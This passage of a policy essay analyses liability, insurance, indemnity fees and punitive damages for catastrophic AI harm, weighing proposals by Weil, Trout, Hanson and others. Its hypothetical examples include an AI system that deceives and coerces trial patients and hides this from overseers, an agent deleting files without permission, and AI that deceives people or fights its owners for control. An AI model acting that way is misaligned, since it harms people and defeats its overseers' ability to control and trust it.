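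A shipowner loses its liability limit if it meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that such damage would probably result. Spain's Supreme Court found in 2016 that the owner of the *Prestige*, which broke up off Galicia in 2002, had lost its limit. Spanish courts later put the damage at about €1.6bn, roughly nine times what the conventions made available, but Spain spent years trying to collect from the ship's London insurer. The limit in the US Oil Pollution Act is easier to break, since gross negligence or a breach of a federal safety regulation is enough. BP waived its $75m limit after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

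Congress set up a vaccine injury fund in 1986, when American manufacturers were leaving the market. The fund is financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, and it has paid out more than $5bn. If a listed injury appears within a set time after the vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000. But creating a fund does not ensure that victims can collect from it. COVID-19 vaccines fall under a much less generous programme, which has paid only a few dozen of more than 10,000 claims.

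Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage and created a victims' fund with no fixed budget. Families who used the fund gave up their right to sue the airlines. About 97% of the families of the dead took part, and the fund paid out roughly $7bn in less than three years. It could pay this quickly because taxpayers provided all of the money.

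### Arguments over the cap

Insurers need to know the most they could lose, so a cap makes cover easier to buy. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned reactors challenged the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents. The US Supreme Court upheld the cap, finding that an assured compensation fund and the waiver of legal defences were a fair exchange for the right to sue without limit.

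Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays. A legal cap set well above the company's assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would therefore give victims more than unlimited liability does.

The main objection to a liability cap is that it subsidises the risky activity. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy for American nuclear power at about $22m a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3m. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. The estimates differ so much because the subsidy depends on the probability of accidents that have hardly ever happened. Any estimate for AI would be even less certain.

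Trout suggests that a cap much higher than about $200bn would not make AI developers more careful and would only lead them to do less. Shavell considers doing less the right response if an activity causes more harm than it is worth. The claim about care is also doubtful, because the emergency switch described earlier pays for itself only if the developer has more than about $400bn to lose. A $500bn cap could therefore lead the developer to install the switch when a $200bn cap would not.

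### The update failure under a Price-Anderson design

If ten large AI developers each pledge to pay up to $1.5bn after an accident, and insurance covers another $500m, the cap is $15.5bn, close to the nuclear cap. The table counts the 8 provable deaths at $6m each and assumes that courts find the developer liable.

| | Economic-loss rule applies | All financial losses count | $1tn catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
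| Claims | $0.75bn | $7.75bn | $1,000bn |
| Insurers pay | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Each of the ten developers pays | $25m | $725m | $1.5bn |
| Left for Congress to consider | Nothing | Nothing | $984.5bn |

In the first column the scheme pays every valid claim, but the 3 million other people still get nothing. If a legislature also lifted the bar on purely financial loss, the scheme would pay all $7.75bn, whereas the developer alone could pay only $5bn.

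The scheme also reduces the developer's own stake to $725m. The $12m precaution described earlier would then save the developer less than $1.5m a year, so the developer would skip it. But the precaution would save the other nine developers a combined $13m a year and the insurers another $1m, so they would have good reason to force the developer to take it if they could inspect its work and punish it.

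After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose history the political scientist Joseph Rees tells in *Hostages of Each Other*. The institute inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout recounts that when one company ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to the removal of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

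In the third column, victims would receive only about 1.5 cents on the dollar, and that assumes the other developers could still pay. After Fukushima, Japan eventually shut down all its reactors, including undamaged ones. If a catastrophe led governments to withdraw every model of the same kind, all ten companies might lose their income just as their premiums fell due.

### Compulsory cover for AI

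Trout would make developers of frontier models strictly liable, up to a cap, for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define these occurrences by cost, by the kind of technical failure, or by what the event affected, such as power grids. A developer could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit her losses.

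The developer's liability would also be exclusive, so victims of the update failure could not sue the supplier, even if it had turned off human review. This would save years of argument over how to divide the blame, but it would remove the supplier's legal reason to leave the review on. Trout replies that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than their customers can, and that customers have less influence as models become more autonomous. This argument is weaker where the customer controls a simple safety setting. A law could let the developer recover money from a customer that switched one off.

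Insurance would be compulsory partly because developers cannot pay for catastrophes, and partly because the companies that race ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, which economists call the winner's curse. A yearly premium makes even an overconfident founder pay a definite cost now for an uncertain future loss.

Cyber insurers' poor record is an obvious objection to compulsory insurance, but Trout expects AI insurers to do better. They would have to pool their money to cover such large losses, so they would not compete by demanding fewer precautions. Customers also could not switch to another insurer, which would make it easier to give them unwelcome advice. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs specialist engineers to inspect reactors and shares its findings with policyholders.

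In an article on regulation by insurance, Trout prefers an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks to one that also includes routine accidents. He would bar pure captives, insurers that a company owns and uses only to insure itself, because the company would still bear its own risk. He favors a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, but the AI market is so concentrated that a mutual would have few members to share a loss, whereas the nuclear industry has dozens of sites. Trout and colleagues therefore add catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens, and government backstops.

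### The state as last insurer

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory government programme for harms that no private insurer could cover. He argues that governments already act as unpaid insurers, since they cannot credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an essential industry after a disaster, so they might as well charge for this cover in advance. Every developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run.

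Indemnity fees should reflect risk. The NRC used to set its fees by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed number, so the fees gave operators no reason to run the reactor more carefully. Trout proposes having a government agency estimate how bad various disasters would be, and surveying experts, including the developers, on how likely they are.

Developers would want to understate the risk, so he suggests a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and an answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 30% of respondents put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000 but respondents had predicted on average that only 15% would, those who gave that answer earn the bonus. The method is based on the assumption that people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than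 other people expect, so respondents can expect to score best by answering honestly. To stop a developer from lowering its own fee, the agency could ignore its answers when calculating that fee. Most respondents would have to be independent, and the agency would have to fine collusion heavily.

The fees would partly fund safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing, which adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total. A project receives $9m if one developer gives $9m, but $81m if nine developers give $1m each, with the state paying the other $72m. The formula favours research that many companies want but none would fund alone, though it also gives a company an incentive to pose as several contributors.

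Trout's proposal may repeat the fault he finds in the nuclear fees. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. In the update failure, a fee equal to the expected catastrophic harm would be $10m a year. If the emergency switch cut the fee to $5m, the developer would install it. But if the fee depended only on compute and on experts' view of models of that size, one developer's switch would barely change it. For the fee to reflect the switch, the survey would have to ask about particular companies' precautions, which outside experts know least about.

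No government can compensate for human extinction, as Trout acknowledges. For that risk, the fee could only discourage dangerous training, as a tax would. He presents the programme as an addition to regulation, with an expiry date so that lawmakers have to reconsider it.

### Harm that crosses borders

The 10,000 client firms affected by the update failure could be in 40 countries. Tran argues that AI supply chains make such cross-border harm normal, and gives the example of a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives patients bad advice, local courts can hear claims against the local company, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

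A national court must first decide whether it has power over a foreign defendant, and even if it does, it may send the case elsewhere. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, the Indian government sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. The judge sent the case to India in 1986, partly because the witnesses and evidence were there, and Union Carbide settled for $470m in 1989.

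The court must then choose which country's law applies. Courts in the EU normally use the law of the place where the damage occurred, so in the update failure French firms might recover their lost profits while German firms in the same position would not. Finally, the claimant has to collect the money. In 2011 a court in Ecuador ordered Chevron to pay billions of dollars for oil pollution, but the company had no significant assets there. An American judge barred enforcement in the United States after finding that the claimants' lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud.

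States have avoided these obstacles for space accidents. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object is liable, without proof of fault and without a cap, for injury or property damage the object causes on the ground. The victim's government can claim directly from the launching state without anyone first suing in that state's courts. If the two governments cannot settle the claim, a commission can decide it, but the decision is binding only if both agreed to that in advance.

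Canada used the convention after *Cosmos 954*, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over the country's northern territories in January 1978. The search and clean-up cost about C$14m. Canada claimed C$6m, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3m without admitting liability. A government can therefore obtain money from a rival power without going to court or explaining why the machine failed, but Canada recovered only about a fifth of its costs, after three years. The case was also unusually simple, because nobody disputed whose satellite it was and no individual victims were waiting for payment.

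A similar treaty for AI would make the United States responsible for most of the leading developers, which it has little reason to accept. Tran expects rivalry between states to obstruct such cooperation and does not propose a specific institution. The comparison with nuclear power, vaccines, finance and environmental harm yields principles that might transfer to AI, including strict liability, channelling and shared funds. European countries already combine these for nuclear accidents. The operator pays first, then the state where the plant is, and then all the states in the scheme together, up to €1.5bn in total.

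Tran also asks why taxpayers should underwrite AI companies at all. Vaccines protect even people who never take them, and nuclear plants generate electricity with low carbon dioxide emissions, but many AI products offer no comparable public benefit. This objection is strong against a free state guarantee but much weaker against Trout's programme, in which the companies pay for the risk.

### Bills that would shield developers

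Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers without creating a fund for their victims. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and OpenAI supported it. Several AI policy experts considered it more extreme than the bills OpenAI had backed before, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026).

The bill applies to models trained with more than $100m of computing. It covers "critical harms", which Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, at least $1bn of property damage, or the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had published its safety protocols and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.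 According to BillTrack50, a developer could also meet the publication requirements by accepting the EU's safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, and the Act would lapse if overlapping federal rules took effect.

The oil conventions contain a similar test of recklessness, but a tanker owner that was not reckless still pays up to its limit, and a fund pays more. Under SB 3444, the victims of a developer that was careless but not reckless would get nothing. The bill would also let a careless developer owe less for causing more harm. The update failure, with $0.2bn of property damage and 8 provable deaths, would probably fall below the bill's thresholds, so the developer would remain fully liable. If the same mistake caused the $1tn catastrophe, the developer would owe nothing, so liability would give it no reason to buy the emergency switch.

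Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate's committee on AI and social media on 18 February. The committee's deadline was 24 April. The frontier AI law that Illinois enacted was SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York.

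U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield AI developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish details of how their models work and have not been reckless. The bill is based on the idea that a doctor can check the model's advice, which is true only if she has the time and information.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have let a company defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body had certified its model, unless the company had acted with intentional misconduct. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), its analysis of that version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that immunity removes a reason to take care and makes injured people bear losses for which they are not responsible. The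 state's Chamber of Commerce and its consumer lawyers both opposed the bill. A later draft replaced the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut.

The final version, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, contains neither protection (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It requires a state agency to designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An executive order of 18 September requires the agency to publish its criteria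 for auditors by May 2027.

The final wording probably changes little, since American courts already treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. The earlier drafts would have changed far more. Under the first, the families of the 8 patients in the update failure would have lost if the agent had a certificate, even with clear evidence of carelessness. Under the law as enacted, a jury can weigh the audit against everything else the developer knew. An audit may also help the families. If the auditor had warned that the agent shipped updates to hospitals without review, and the developer had ignored the warning, the report would be some of their best evidence.

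## Charging for near misses through punitive damages

Even with a well-designed cap or fund, nobody can pay for a $1tn catastrophe after it happens. Some scholars would therefore charge developers earlier, through punitive damages for near misses, which are failures that do modest harm but could have become catastrophes.

### Multiplying the damages

Polinsky and Shavell's argument for punitive damages comes down to a short formula. If h is the harm and q is the share of harms that lead to payment, total damages in each successful case should be

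h / q

If a company's chatbot leaks bank details, for example, and only one victim in four can trace her $3,000 loss to the leak, a court should award that victim $12,000, of which $9,000 is punitive.

The formula fails when a catastrophe causes more harm than the developer can pay for. A developer with $5bn that causes $1tn of harm can pay only 0.5% of it, so a court that multiplied the damages by 200 would collect nothing more. The rest has to come from other cases, and *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting it from smaller ones that reveal the same danger.

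Weil's main example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. Weil supposes that 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that a jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost of $2bn, or $20m per patient, which the jury would add as punitive damages to each patient's $100,000. The company could not have known beforehand that its system would fail so mildly.

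Only the risk of uninsurable harm would count towards punitive damages. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil says that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10bn. He would start with a low threshold for what counts as uninsurable and let developers raise it by buying more cover. A developer with a $100bn policy would pay ordinary damages up to that amount, and punitive damages only for the risk of greater harm.

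### Weil's formula

Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages S for one claimant are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from the company's conduct for which nobody could ever collect damages, such as the $2bn in the clinical trial. CP is the claimant's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the company should expect to cause, so CP / CT is the claimant's share of that total.

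The last fraction gives more weight to injuries that resemble the catastrophe. EP measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving the expected injury also halves the risk, EP is 1. If halving the injury cuts the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the company's compensable harms.

For example, suppose an agent does $30m of harm by deleting files without permission and $10m by quoting wrong prices. Preventing the deletions would reduce the risk of catastrophe proportionally, but preventing the pricing mistakes would not reduce it at all. EP is then 1 for the people who lost files and 0 for the customers who saw wrong prices, and EA, the average weighted by harm, is 0.75. If N is $120m, the people who lost files share all of it (120 × 30/40 × 1/0.75), and the customers who saw wrong prices receive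 only compensatory damages.

The design usefully rewards precautions that make a catastrophe less likely, because they reduce the developer's punitive damages even if the number of small accidents stays the same. A precaution that prevents only small accidents saves the developer compensation but leaves N unchanged.

Weil says CT should be the harm the company expected to cause, but he then suggests measuring it by the compensable harm the system has actually done, which can give a different result. In the update failure, the developer's agent has a 1% chance of failing each year and a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $1tn of harm, so N is $10m a year. If courts award only the $0.2bn of damaged data and equipment, expected compensable harm is $2m a year. Each dollar of compensation therefore carries five dollars of punitive damages, and a failure costs the developer an extra $1bn.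 Over a century with one failure, the developer pays $1bn in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the $1tn risk over that period.

If a court instead divided by the $0.2bn of actual damage, the extra charge would be only $10m per failure, or $100,000 a year on average. The clinical trial has the same problem unless a visible failure was certain. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, the company would expect to pay $200m for a risk worth $2bn. Courts can avoid the mistake by asking how likely a failure of this kind, once begun, was to become a catastrophe.

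### What the charge would do in the update failure

The $1bn charge for the update failure is five times the $0.2bn of recoverable loss. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the charge would be $10bn, or fifty times. (Counting the lost profits that followed from destroyed data would bring the ratios down to about 1.4 and 14.)

A $1bn charge works well. The emergency switch costs $2m a year and halves the chance of catastrophe, and it would cut the expected charge from $10m a year to $5m. That saving gives a developer a reason to buy the switch, even if it had ignored the catastrophe because it would already be bankrupt.

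At $10bn the charge has no effect on that decision. The switch would cut it to $5bn, but either amount would take everything the developer has. The same is true if a legislature has made the developer liable for all $7.7bn of financial losses. So Weil's method works only if the near miss leaves the company able to pay, or if compulsory insurance also covers punitive damages, which some states forbid insuring.

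### Counting danger signs

Robin Hanson, an economist, published a similar idea in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson himself worries less about this than many people do, and he wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. He reasoned that for every such disaster there would be many similar failures that stopped short. His formula for total damages is

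D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. Legislators would choose M, a positive sum, and F, a number above 1. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the system improved itself, acted as an agent, worked across a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, stole other people's property, or was monitored negligently by its owner. Liability would be strict and insurance compulsory.

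Suppose M is $10m and F is 3. If the update failure involved two of the signs (an agent and negligent monitoring), the developer would owe $210m × 9, or about $1.9bn. An intrusion with only $1m of harm but five signs would cost its developer $11m × 243, or about $2.7bn. The charge depends more on the danger than on the damage, as a near-miss charge should.

However, the result depends heavily on small judgments. If the jury also decided that the coding agent worked across a wide range of tasks, the bill for the update failure would triple to $5.7bn and bankrupt the developer. Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted the formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but that many of the conditions are matters of degree and equal weights are hard to justify. Weil's own formula measures the right thing but needs numbers that are hard to find. Legislators could combine the two by using evaluations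 to set in advance how much each danger sign adds to damages. Weil says he would welcome a formula with easier inputs if someone could devise a good one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of AI disaster, said Hanson's scheme might help if governments enforced it worldwide. A blog post, also called *foom liability*, describes how its writer first saw the idea as a near-total ban on advanced AI, then came to support compulsory insurance of $10bn to $100bn for the most ambitious developers. The first reaction is partly right, since a developer that can't buy the insurance can't operate.

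### What American courts allow

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which in most states the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not. Weil thinks claimants will rarely be able to prove this in AI cases. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning does not support requiring malice or recklessness, because a careful company can escape liability just as easily as a malicious one. But many judges and scholars see punitive damages as society's way of condemning bad behaviour, and would find it strange to punish a company that was merely careless, or not careless at all.

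Ramakrishnan suggests that existing law might be enough when a developer knew of a highly significant risk of a particular malfunction and released the model anyway, because the developer might then owe punitive damages under the usual test. The risk reports that developers now publish would help to prove this knowledge. In the update failure, the developer could answer that it knew its agent sometimes made mistakes but reasonably thought the benefits outweighed the risk.

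The Constitution also limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer after a fatal crash. The customer and his wife were awarded $1m in compensation and $145m in punitive damages. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award by six votes to three, and said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process. It left room for higher ratios when a terrible act causes only a small financial loss. That describes some near misses, but not one that does $0.2bn of damage.

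*Exxon v. Baker* (2008) arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. A jury had awarded $5bn in punitive damages, which an appeals court halved. The Supreme Court cut the award to $507.5m, equal to the compensation, because it thought companies should be able to predict what they might owe. The ruling covers maritime cases, so it doesn't bind judges in an ordinary software case, but it suggests the justices might be wary of a number that a jury bases on an unprecedented disaster.

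The table applies both limits to the $0.2bn award, taking nine to one as the largest single-digit ratio.

| Chance that the failure becomes a $1tn catastrophe | Weil's charge | Most a court could award at nine to one | Most at one to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1bn | $0.1bn | $0.1bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1bn | $1bn | $0.2bn |
| 1 in 100 | $10bn | $1.8bn | $0.2bn |

A limit that cuts the charge this far also removes the reward for making a catastrophe less likely. Under a one-to-one limit, a developer whose failures have a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe would owe $0.2bn with or without the switch, so it wouldn't buy the switch.

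*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more basic obstacle than either ratio. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5m in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. It may consider the danger to others only when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. (Oregon's highest court later upheld the whole award on other grounds.)

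Weil's charge is mostly for danger to people outside the lawsuit. Courts can count harm that might have happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10m in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But the Court explained in *Williams* that it had meant potential harm to the claimant. If the 10,000 client firms sued together and would have borne 22% of the $1bn catastrophe, they could count only $220m. The switch would then save the developer about $1.1m a year, which is less than it costs.

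Courts also compare punitive damages with the fines that legislators have set for similar conduct. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1m per violation, which would make a $1bn award look extreme.

Trout warns that Weil's approach could violate due process and would require a change across all of tort law. A state statute limited to AI would avoid the second problem, since legislators can drop the malice requirement for one kind of case. Weil argues that such a statute would also give companies notice, which is one requirement of due process. Notice might persuade a court to accept a higher ratio, but it doesn't address *Williams*, which rests partly on a company's right to defend itself against each person it allegedly harmed. Legislators could largely avoid *Williams* by having the state collect the charge as a penalty, like the fines for creating a risk in English safety law. The constitutional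 ban on excessive fines would still apply.

Sending punitive damages to the state, or part of them to the AI safety fund that Weil suggests, would also prevent windfalls for claimants. Otherwise, a patient in the clinical trial would receive 201 times her loss. Neither compensation nor Weinrib's idea of repairing a wrong can explain the other 200 times her loss. Georgia already takes 75% of punitive damages in product liability cases, after legal costs. The claimant still needs a large enough share to make suing worthwhile.

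Punitive damages also require a plaintiff with a valid claim. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers but damages nothing, the economic-loss rule may leave no award to add punitive damages to, unless the court accepts Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care.

### Putting a price on the catastrophe

The update failure is simple because its worst outcome has a known cost of $1tn. Real disasters have no set price, and extinction is the hardest to value. It would leave no claimant, court or recipient for the money, so the only question is how much to charge for the risk beforehand.

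In the podcast, Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths, and one in a million of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, and the second to about 8,000. At the US Department of Transportation's $13.7m per life, the extinction risk would cost $110bn, far more than most AI companies could pay. But that value per life is based on wage data, which can't really be used to price a risk to everyone at once.

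The figure also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Economists usually discount future losses, and the result depends largely on the rate they choose. A life valued at $13.7m in 200 years is worth about $37,000 today at a discount rate of 3% a year, and about $1.9m at 1%. Many philosophers reject discounting lives altogether, and others doubt that preventing someone's existence harms anybody.

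In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600tn, which he considered conservative. He used the figure to ask whether some physics experiments were worth a tiny chance of destroying the planet. It comes to about $75,000 per person alive today.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 why the calculation may have no finite answer. His theorem was about climate change but applies wherever evidence about extreme outcomes is scarce. Suppose a failure has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1tn of harm, a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing $10tn and a 1-in-25,000 chance of causing $100tn. These outcomes add $1bn, $2bn and $4bn to the expected harm. If harm ten times as large is always only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call such a risk fat-tailed.

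Weitzman's own version makes two assumptions. With only a short record of past events, the estimated probability of an outcome falls too slowly as the outcome gets worse, and each lost dollar hurts more as people approach having nothing. Together, these assumptions can make the expected loss unbounded. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the second assumption treats total ruin as infinitely bad, whereas people accept small risks of death when they drive to work. Weitzman accepted that any real estimate needs an upper bound, based for instance on what people pay for safety, but he stressed that the estimate then depends heavily on the bound.

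An infinite price for a catastrophe would be unpayable. It would also give a developer nothing to gain by being careful, because halving an infinite expected harm would still leave an infinite charge. This is a good argument for a statute that sets one ceiling value for any catastrophe, including extinction, so that juries decide only how likely the catastrophe was. The table shows how much the choice of value matters for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

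| Price of extinction | Total | Charge for a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| $13.7m for each person alive | $110,000tn | $110bn |
| Posner's estimate | $600tn | $600m |
| A fixed ceiling of $1tn | $1tn | $1m |

No fixed ceiling is a true price for the harm, and $1tn is absurdly low for the death of everyone. But the ceiling only has to be high enough to make sensible precautions financially worthwhile for the developer. For the emergency switch, $400bn is enough. A precaution that reduced the risk by the same amount but cost $100m a year would need a ceiling of $20tn. The charge for each near miss would then be $20bn, four times what the developer has, so no ceiling could make up for the developer's lack of money.

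### Guesses, hidden failures and missing warnings

A jury must still estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil would have evaluators list the ways a system could cause one, then test whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. The sum of the expected harms would give a minimum for N. Jurors would have to judge the risk as it appeared when the company released the system, without raising their estimate because something later went wrong. This is fair to the company, but it weakens Weil's argument that jurors will be better informed than regulators because they have seen the system fail. He reconciles the two by treating the failure as evidence of what the developer should have known, a distinction that jurors may find hard to apply.

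Trout expects such estimates to be improvised, to vary widely and to ignore much of the available information. Weil answers that variation does little harm if the estimates are right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. This argument holds only for companies that can pay every award. Suppose nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $10bn. The average award is $1bn, but a developer with $5bn in assets expects to pay only $500m.

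Trout also thinks companies may see good lawyers as a less risky investment than safety measures. In the update failure, lawyers who halved the expected award would save the developer $5m a year, as much as the switch does. Companies can also hire lawyers to fight ordinary damages, but lawyers have more room to argue about the probability of an unprecedented event than about a repair bill. This is Trout's best argument for charging companies a fee in advance, although his fee relies on estimates of the same probabilities.

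Larger damages also give a developer more reason to keep near misses secret. Nobody could hide an update that stopped 10,000 firms, but the developer could avoid finding out how close it came to causing something worse. If its logs show that the agent nearly sent the update to power companies, destroying the logs before anyone sues could save the developer $1bn. In Ramakrishnan's view, ordinary liability already gives developers an incentive not to look for risks, and larger damages would add to it.

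Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone and has not taken reasonable steps to discover and report the incident, or has not hired credible independent investigators. If the harm was catastrophic, directors and officers could be personally liable. These rules are easier to apply than Weil's formula, because a jury can determine whether a company reported an incident much more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. They would also work well alongside Weil's charge. However, Ramakrishnan doubts that any such reform can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant.

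He also warns that, in the years between a failure and a judgment, a company that expects a ruinous award may gamble on a risky new model, since it has little left to lose and only a huge profit can save it. Punitive damages strengthen this temptation by increasing the award.

Weil's proposal fails if a danger produces no near misses. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might harm nobody until someone uses it to start a pandemic. A system that hides its aims until it can act on them may also behave perfectly beforehand. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) accepts that developers would then have too little reason to prevent the catastrophe. Weil adds in the podcast that the proposal depends more on companies expecting near misses than on near misses happening, because a company that expects to pay for them will try to avoid them. He also worries that companies might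 remove the small failures without reducing the large risk.

In the update failure example, the yearly risk of catastrophe costs $10m, and the developer can pay at most $5bn for one failure. Failures must therefore have at least about a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year for the charges to cover the risk, even before compensation. If better testing made small failures rarer than that but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the developer could escape part of the cost, because the rule depends on small failures as warnings.

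### Liability or regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI, and then support the regulators. They point out that companies can pay only a limited amount, and that judges may take years or decades to develop new rules, partly because most claims settle. They also fear the winner's curse, in which the most overconfident companies take the biggest risks.

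Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece. He argued that regulators must estimate the same risks as jurors, but earlier and with less information, and must also decide what to do about them. He agreed that courts move slowly, and proposed that legislators announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance. In his view, insurers would restrain overconfident companies, since a developer that could neither buy insurance nor raise the money to insure itself could not release its system. He rejected the Price-Anderson Act as a model because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. He therefore thought AI developers should bear the risk above any cap.

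Weil's comparison with regulators is only partly right. To decide whether to require the emergency switch, a regulator needs to know only whether the yearly chance of a $1tn catastrophe is above 1 in 250,000. Whether it is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000 makes no difference. A jury applying his formula must choose a number, and those two probabilities lead to awards that differ a hundredfold. Regulation is therefore easier when a good precaution is already known. Liability is better at encouraging companies to look for precautions that nobody has thought of, which no regulator can require.

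*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) compares the two more formally, using a model of products such as self-driving cars that can cause both ordinary accidents and large-scale harm too great for full liability. Charging more than the actual loss for ordinary accidents can raise welfare, even if companies then do less research, because it discourages them from giving AI too much autonomy. That supports Weil's basic idea. But when research can target the extreme risk specifically, no liability rule in the model achieves the best outcome, and Chen and Hua conclude in the version published in *The Economic Journal* that regulation limiting the risk can do better. The emergency switch raises the same problem, because it doesn't prevent the ordinary accidents that lead to lawsuits. Weil's formula would reward companies directly for the switch, but only if jurors can tell how much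 it reduces the risk.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that an extreme disaster would cost so much that managers tend to put it out of their minds, so liability alone gives them only a weak reason to prevent one. This criticism is sound for ordinary damages but applies less to Weil's charge, which replaces a bankruptcy that managers can ignore with a $1bn bill they are much more likely to receive. Still, a 1% yearly chance of that bill is easy to neglect in a company racing its rivals.

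For everyday harms, Ball would let developers and business customers divide the risk by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms, in exchange for protection from tort claims. He suggests that the contracts could also compensate bystanders. But neither side would have much reason to pay for generous terms for bystanders, and the 3 million people in the update failure would have no part in the negotiation. For catastrophes, he instead suggests technical standards or collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

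Weil wants other policies for problems that liability can't solve. If one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and a leading developer then rushes to release a dangerous system, no court would make the first company pay. Strict rules in one country could lead developers to move to another, where victims might be unable to collect, so he suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Safety research benefits companies that don't pay for it, which is a reason for prizes and subsidies. And if governments take over the leading developers, the threat of damages will have little effect, since officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.
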